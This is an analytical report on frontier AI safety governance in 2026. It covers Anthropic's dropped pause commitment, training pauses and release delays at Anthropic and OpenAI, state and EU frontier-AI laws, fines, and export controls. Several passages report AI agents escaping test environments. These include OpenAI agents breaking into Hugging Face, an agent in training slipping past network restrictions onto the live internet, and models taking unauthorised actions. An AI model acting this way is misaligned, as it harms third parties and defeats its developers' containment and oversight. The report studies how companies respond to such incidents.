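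Some people lost trust in Anthropic after the change because they had understood the pause commitment as binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. The escape clause is only a partial defence, because Anthropic put it in a footnote. Some of the people who relied on the promise may be employees, since Dario Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. An employee who turned down another job because of the promise can't easily reverse that decision.

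Anthropic was still drawing criticism for the change nine months later. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organisers cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. The signatories also accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

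The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have been upset about the pause. The criticism may also discourage other companies from making promises, if breaking one hurts a company's reputation more than never making it. Amazon and xAI, for example, never had conditions for halting development, so nobody can accuse them of abandoning any.

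### How costly thresholds put pressure on the tests

Karnofsky's other argument for the change was that Anthropic's tests had come under pressure because crossing a threshold would trigger requirements the company could not realistically meet. He thinks the company's judgements stayed reasonable, and no public evidence contradicts him, but it is easy to see how such pressure could distort them.

Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a new model has reached a threshold, and the framework requires them to assume that it has unless they can show otherwise. If the consequence is a set of filters costing $20 million, it is easy for them to be cautious. If it is a pause costing $2 billion, the evidence is the same, but a hundred times as much money depends on their decision. Without lying, staff might order another round of tests, give more weight to the reassuring results, or decide on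 reflection that 30% was too high.

When the evidence is too strong for a company to avoid an inconvenient result, the same pressure can affect what it does after the test. In February OpenAI accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex might be High, then took a narrow view of which safeguards that required. It declared Astra Critical even though that finding triggered a halt, the most expensive consequence in its framework. This counts against the idea that companies will always avoid an inconvenient result. But OpenAI could decide for itself which safeguards would end the halt, which made the result easier to admit.

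Without a pause at stake, Anthropic's testers should find it easier to report bad news. The August Risk Report, with its higher risk rating and doubts about Model 2, is what Karnofsky would have hoped for. But the models had also become more capable, and the company might have said the same under the old rules. The drawback is that a frank assessment now obliges Anthropic to do less.

### Can a company bind itself?

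At the Seoul summit, the companies kept the right to change their approach as long as they explained why. Rules that a company can change can still affect what it does, as Anthropic's filters against biological weapons suggest, because changing them leads staff to ask awkward questions and critics to organise.

Suppose that weakening any safety rule would cost a company $50 million in lost goodwill. The company would keep a rule that required $20 million of filters but rewrite one that required a $2 billion pause. Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake. Still, a self-written rule seems most likely to fail when the commercial stakes are highest, which may well be when the models are most dangerous.

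Advance notice would make it harder for companies to change their internal rules. OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before it launched Claude Opus 4. If each company had published the new wording 60 days earlier, staff and outsiders could have objected while the company still had time to respond. Notice would have made no difference at xAI, which didn't change its rule before releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

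Requiring someone else's approval is useful only if that person is in a position to refuse. A company's directors usually want the launch as much as its managers do. An outside evaluator would lose less by refusing, and could also decide whether a "clarification" actually changes a rule. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a company releases a model.

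A delay would be stronger than a warning because the old rule would stay in force in the meantime. For example, looser wording could apply only to models whose training began after the company published it. OpenAI could not then have used its February note to justify its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, and a company would gain nothing by weakening a rule just before a launch. Anthropic could still have removed the pause commitment for later models, but not for any it was already training.

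Delays would also keep bad rules in force for longer. Anthropic went from version 3.0 in late February to version 3.4 in July, about one revision every five weeks, and some of those revisions may have been improvements. A company could delay only the looser rules and let stricter ones take effect immediately. But version 3.0 both removed the pause commitment and added Risk Reports, so someone would have to decide whether the revision as a whole was stricter or looser. The company could also repeal the delay, unless the delay applied to its own repeal.

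## Training pauses and delayed releases in 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but over the next nine months it and OpenAI held back training or releases at least six times. Written rules required very little of this restraint. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which models had attacked real computer systems, and each stopped only part of a company's work.

Several of the pauses affected only one stage of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a new model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, and reinforcement learning comes later.

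| When | What the company held back | What continued | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | Use by selected partners | Leaders' judgement |
| July and August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | An incident, plus a written rule for one model |
| Summer | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some hacking tests | Other training | Incidents, one of which an outside tester reported |
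| Late September | OpenAI: all training of its most capable models, for up to 11 days | Work on less capable models | An incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of earlier models | Staff concerns |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research, and sales of existing models | Leaders' judgement |

### Limited access to Claude Mythos

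In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, according to The Insider's *Новая модель ИИ Anthropic «сбежала» из изолированного компьютера*, a Russian news report. The model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser that Anthropic tried it on. Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company's leaders probably restricted the model voluntarily.

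The general public had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company.

If he is right, this was probably the most expensive of the year's decisions, since it kept a finished model from most customers for about four months. But Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve the model to everyone, in which case it gave up less than he suggests. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group got around the restriction on the day Anthropic announced Mythos.

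The Commerce Department's export controls then interrupted sales. According to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. Customers lost access to two finished products for 19 days, whereas a pause in training leaves existing products on sale.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI quickly stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold. Smaller runs continued, and safety research had priority in moving to the newly secured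 systems. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. A written rule clearly mattered in Astra's case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI had published that requirement in April 2025, 16 months before it had the test result.

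Even so, OpenAI's agents had just attacked a third party's systems, so the company had good reason to be careful with a model that was even better at hacking. The rule may have made the response faster or broader, but OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls without it. The wider pause in reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to the rule, because the pause wasn't limited to Astra. OpenAI told reporters that it was raising its standards as models improved, not simply reacting to the break-in.

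The pause seems to have had a modest effect on Astra's launch. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* quotes Sam Altman as saying on 7 August that the company needed "a little longer" to release the model safely. OpenAI released it in September.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to the company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the safety case (a written argument that the training was safe enough) relied on the model being unable to get online. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the agent's model,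 which could be a considerable loss if the model was nearly finished.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. These fixes are better evidence of the pause's value than its length is, since a company can stop training for weeks without making anything safer.

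The safety case probably helped here. It listed what had to be true for the training to be safe, so when the agent got online, staff could tell that the argument no longer held. They couldn't have learned this from a capability threshold, because the model's abilities hadn't necessarily changed.

On 28 September, before training had resumed, OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. No other decision in 2026 has such a clear link to staff pressure, although after two months of incidents OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to act on the researchers' concerns.

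### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it had also paused some work. It had stopped hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and, briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, it had also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. This was much narrower than a halt to all training, and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by then.

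A set of incidents triggered the pause, beginning with three break-ins during Anthropic's own hacking tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blames poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The institute's report may have influenced the pause, but Anthropic already had its own three incidents to explain.

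*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that stops a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. It had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Those engineers would otherwise have been improving products, so the transfer may have cost Anthropic more than the pause did.

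Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents Anthropic had found. METR initially had eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on the day it disclosed the pause. The pause might have delayed the launch, but it evidently didn't stop the company from releasing a frontier model that summer.

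### The employees' letter

In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development.

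The letter said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the companies' own argument about competitive disadvantage. It didn't ask any company to pause by itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment. He wanted developers to start designing ways to slow down together before the government got involved.

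Some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, asked on X whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter, and added that next time the companies should act before a loss of control. Nolan reports that the incidents prompted the letter. If so, they could also have prompted the pauses, and the order of events doesn't show that the letter caused them.

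The letter also had support from company leaders, so it was not simply staff pressure on management. Amodei signed it, as did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Some of the people who had to approve a pause had signed the letter themselves, though it may have made a pause easier for leaders to defend to investors and colleagues.

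Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised how the company interpreted its framework, called the summer pauses a good first step. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. OpenAI's second pause, less than a month later, supported his point about controls.

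### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

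Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of this kind in its share prospectus on 26 October, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The prospectus said the company had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property. Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as describing the same delay, which seems likely.

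The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in one can bring legal penalties. It also suggests a commercial motive, since model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property. Even a company with no interest in public safety might wait a few weeks to protect them from theft. Amodei's essay also gave alignment as a reason. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Both objections are fair, and without the original schedule, outsiders can't tell whether late chips or engineering trouble would have delayed the run anyway.

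Amodei announced two other restrictions. Under one of them, Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the restriction may cost little at first, but the restriction has no fixed end and could become expensive once another model is ready.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and staff can presumably keep using older models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to require a longer one from every frontier developer. The wait could be a real inconvenience for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code.

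Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and that nobody has said who will check its decisions. METR's embedded evaluators seem well placed to do it.

No known written rule required any of these steps. Even Anthropic's old pause commitment probably wouldn't have applied, because the delay began before there was a model to test. The company's leaders were therefore willing to slow down without a binding promise, and they can end the delay whenever they choose.

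### What six weeks might cost

Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it expects to lose, but its accounts allow a rough calculation. According to a securities filing in early November, its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter. At the same rate of growth, revenue would be about $25 billion in the next quarter.

If all of this growth came from new models, and a six-week delay moved the whole growth curve back by six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion, or 16% of the quarter's revenue. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to about 19.5% over six weeks (46% of a 13-week quarter), and $25 billion divided by 1.195 is $20.9 billion.

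The loss would fall later than the next quarter, because the delayed model still has to go through pretraining, further training and testing before anyone can buy it. The $25 billion stands in for revenue in the quarter when the model would have launched. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Revenue lost in one quarter |
|---|---|
| Revenue grows 47%, all of it because of new models | $4.1 billion |
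| Revenue grows 47%, half of it because of new models | $2.1 billion |
| Revenue grows 20%, all of it because of new models | $1.6 billion |
| Revenue grows 47% because of new models, and rivals also take 5% of what remains | $5.1 billion |

The figure is probably below $4 billion. Some growth comes from new customers for existing models, and from existing customers who find more uses for them. Research also continues during the delay, so the model may be better when released, or need less work after pretraining. Anthropic can use at least some of the idle computing power for other experiments or for serving customers.

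The loss could also be larger. Customers who switch to a rival may not come back when the new Claude is ready. If Anthropic never makes up the six weeks, it will also lose revenue in every later quarter, and the table counts only one quarter. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

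Google was releasing models quickly at the time. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases can't be used to measure what the delay cost Anthropic, because the unbuilt Claude would not have been on sale in November even without the delay. But they suggest that Anthropic can't count on rivals to wait. The greater danger for the company is that customers in 2027 will compare the next Gemini with an ageing Claude.

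Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. Investors had also had a month to react to the disclosure in the prospectus. The rise is therefore little evidence of what the delay will cost, though it makes it hard to argue that announcing a pause badly hurt the share price.

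### How much the delay slows dangerous capabilities

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects the delay to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but thinks it is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a computer model in which AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors. The forecasters compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a restriction. These include fully automating AI research and, later, doing nearly all white-collar work. Because nobody knows how quickly research will speed up, the forecasters consider a wide range of outcomes and report the median delay. The true delay could be well above or below it.

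Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run could set back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because its other research continues. If researchers use the six weeks to find a more efficient training method, the run will start later but produce a better model, making up most of the lost time. The group estimates that the remaining delay to dangerous capabilities is about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, or about two to three days.

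The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, because it applies again with each new frontier model and limits the use of AI to improve AI. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for fully automated AI research and four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. These estimates assume that Anthropic continues what it calls an experiment for much longer than it has promised. A rival that didn't wait could also reach either milestone first.

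Lifland welcomes the six-week delay but thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that good choices by companies and governments can make the risks very small. Their main disagreement, which the delay can't resolve, is about how hard it will be to make highly capable AI safe.

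The forecast also suggests that the $4 billion estimate may be too high. That estimate assumes that Anthropic's commercial progress slips by the full six weeks, while the AI Futures Project expects progress towards dangerous capabilities to slip by two or three days. If revenue slipped by the same two or three days, the same calculation would give a loss of about $200 million to $300 million. A product launch may well slip by more than that, because customers can't use a model until it has finished training. Even a $200 million loss would be at least as much as Anthropic's minimum annual spending on the Accenture programme.

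A delay of a few days could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the new model harder to steal or better behaved. The AI Futures Project estimated only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not those benefits. To judge them, outsiders would need to know which protections Anthropic lacked in November and which of those are working when pretraining begins.

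## When the law requires the same practices

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws for frontier developers since 2024, but no law requires a training delay like Anthropic's. So far these laws mostly require a company to write a safety framework, publish it or send it to a regulator, and follow it. The company decides most of what goes into the framework.

### Who has to do what

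California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds, as does the Illinois law described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's AI Act sets its computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations (DLA Piper, 2025).

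| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same | The same | Models above 10^25 operations, whatever the company's revenue |
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit | Summaries where needed; the full framework and reports go to the regulator |
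| Outside tests or audits | None required | None required | A yearly audit | The company must test its models; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Who writes the standard | The company | The company, though a state office can add rules | The company | Independent experts drafted the Code; the company sets its own risk limits |
| Who checks | The Attorney General; an emergency office receives reports | An office in the state's financial regulator; the Attorney General sues | The auditor, an emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office |
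| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

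The EU's Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter comes closer than any of the state laws to the pause commitment Anthropic gave up, because signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the severe risks acceptable. Each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, so the promise may be easy to keep. But the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power none of the three states gave itself.

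### What lawmakers took out

California and New York both considered stricter rules. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Mission Local reported that eight of the state's members of Congress had written to him calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

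New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she agreed with the legislature. They brought the law into line with California's, and the final text does not contain the ban.

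Lawmakers weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. They removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, which appeared in a draft in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Illinois has since restored the audit requirement, two years earlier than California's draft would have. Its auditors must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The voluntary White House accord has none of these conditions. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents, but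 the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

### What legal force adds

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a lawsuit from the Attorney General as well as the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary one. The law was not yet in force in August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate well above the company's own limit. If xAI did the same today under a framework containing that limit, the state could prove much of its case by comparing the model's dishonesty rate with the limit.

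SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, but they give the state regular information about models the public may never hear of. Companies may not punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

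Under SB 53, the company still decides what its framework requires. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and security, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law amounts to a requirement to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

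The Deep Think dispute at Google shows how much discretion this leaves companies. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. But one of the ten subjects is how the company determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Whether Google had to publish a new one in February 2026 therefore depends partly on Google's own definition.

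A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Staff and outsiders may learn of a looser rule only after the company has started using it.

Supporters of SB 53 told the legislature that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". By the measure that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom applied to treaties, that makes it a shallow law. It can still stop a company from quietly abandoning a practice, and it applies to developers that never promised to follow such practices.

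### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic supported SB 53. Shortly before it took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the state can't directly enforce, but the ban on misleading statements still applies to what the company says about keeping them.

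Anthropic said at the time that its voluntary policy would keep describing what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. Dario Amodei makes a related argument about rigid rules in a footnote to his June 2026 essay. He writes that when safety requirements are a fixed list, those that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest dangers. A company can correct a voluntary policy quickly, but changing a law is much harder.

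That is a reasonable argument for keeping experimental rules out of a legal document, but a weaker one for leaving out safeguards that already work, such as the filters against biological weapons, because SB 53 lets a company revise its framework at any time. The law also gives every developer a motive to keep its framework short and vague, because a company that misses even a few precise promises has broken the law and would probably have complied if it had made fewer, vaguer ones.

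Anthropic removed the pause commitment two months after SB 53 took effect and published its reasons. It could have done the same if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, so the split made little difference to that commitment. The split would matter more if Anthropic broke a promise in the voluntary policy without changing it first.

Putting everything in one document might not have helped either, because Anthropic could have responded by cutting back the voluntary policy. New York may offer a better remedy. Its law requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, and the new state office can make rules. If the office uses that power to require specific safeguards, a thin framework will no longer be enough. Gallagher expects that, without such rules, an auditor would find that Anthropic follows its compliance framework, because the company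 designed it to be easy to follow.

### Fines and compliance costs

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in the $1 million maximum fine in about eight minutes and the $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in about 23 minutes. Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for operating without the required disclosure statement, which over a full year would come to $365,000, or just under three minutes of revenue.

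The size of the fine relative to the profit from breaking the rule matters more. The estimated cost of Anthropic's six-week delay ranged from about $200 million to $5 billion, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.5% of what a company might save by not waiting. In the game with two companies, a company still does better by shipping untested when the penalty is that small. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on its $35 billion in revenue for the year to September, which is large enough to matter. California could allege several violations at once, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them.

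As far as anyone can tell, complying is also cheap. The official estimates for SB 53 cover only the state's costs, so the table adds two rough calculations of the companies' costs.

| Cost | Amount | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by California's Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | Eight staff and outside consultants; the state pays |
| A developer's share of New York's costs | $400,000 a year | New York spends $2 million, as California does, and five developers split it equally |
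| Staff inside one large developer | $10 million a year | Twenty people at $500,000 each, deliberately on the high side |
| Tests before one release | $235,000 | Wilson's 2024 estimate; none of the three states sets a minimum amount of testing |

The $10 million for staff would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. Illinois's audits will add to this cost from 2028, by an amount that depends on how thorough they are. None of the figures includes the cost of delay, because the state laws don't require any.

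Responding to an incident costs far more. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned about 7,000 processors to searching its old training and test records for unauthorised activity by its agents, at more than $500,000 a day. That is about $3 per processor per hour, so the figure probably covers little besides computing. The review could last months, and two days of it cost as much as the largest fine under SB 53. This expense gives OpenAI a much stronger financial reason to contain its agents than the fine does, though it isn't an estimate of what complying with the law costs.

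### Enforcement so far

California has not announced any penalty under SB 53. The first public accusation, made in February 2026, was that OpenAI lacked safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". That month the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was still building a programme to oversee AI companies, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

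The state did not consider the July break-in at Hugging Face serious enough for SB 53's reporting duty, Mission Local reports. The break-in came after about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, KQED reports.

This is because the law counts only three kinds of event as incidents. The first is death or injury that results from someone getting at a model's weights or from a developer losing control of a model. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Agents that break into another company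 without hurting anyone can easily fall outside all three.

Bonta opened an investigation anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October. Around the same time, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an inquiry into the whole industry, and Iowa's attorney general was leading 15 states in seeking information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

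In November Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The nuisance and unfair competition laws are much older than SB 53. They may be more useful to the state, because they let a court order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

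The changes that can be traced to SB 53 are in companies' documents. Anthropic wrote its compliance framework because of the law, and xAI replaced its framework with a new one. There is no public example of a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of SB 53. Some effects could be hidden, since incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised yearly figures on incidents in January 2027, which should at least show whether companies are reporting any.

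### How Washington took two models off the market

The most forceful legal action against a frontier model in 2026 used national security export controls rather than any of these laws. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them. Fortune (2026) reports that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law often treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

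Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to find out which of its customers were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that developers may now need ways to check their users' nationality.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The government had banned only access by foreigners, but Anthropic complied by withdrawing its best models completely for about twenty days.

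The order changed what Anthropic sold, and apparently the safeguards too. It also cost Anthropic more than any state fine could. The company's revenue that quarter was about $11.4 billion, or $125 million a day. If the withdrawal reduced revenue by only 1% for 19 days, it cost about $24 million.

The episode is less encouraging as a model for safety regulation. The order came after the models had been released and customers had started using them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A company can't easily test for that before a launch, and another official might interpret it differently.

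### Why Anthropic now asks for binding tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for much stronger regulation than his company had supported before. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have required pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better laws later. He thinks that evidence has now arrived, above all in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws in important software.

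He compares frontier models to aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. A public agency could do the testing, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

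Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Developers would have to publish regular risk reports, similar to those Anthropic already writes. In November, Amodei added a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

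In the two-company game, a penalty can make testing the better choice for both companies. A law could impose that penalty, which may be why a developer would want one. A company that already tests heavily would also give up less than its rivals under such a law, so Anthropic's proposal could be both sincere and good for its business.

One national law would also be simpler for developers than fifty different ones. The three states with frontier laws make up roughly 40% of the American AI market by lawmakers' estimate (Dougherty, 2026), so companies already have to take those laws seriously. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety requirements for frontier developers, according to Gallagher. Anthropic argued in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's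 own proposal.

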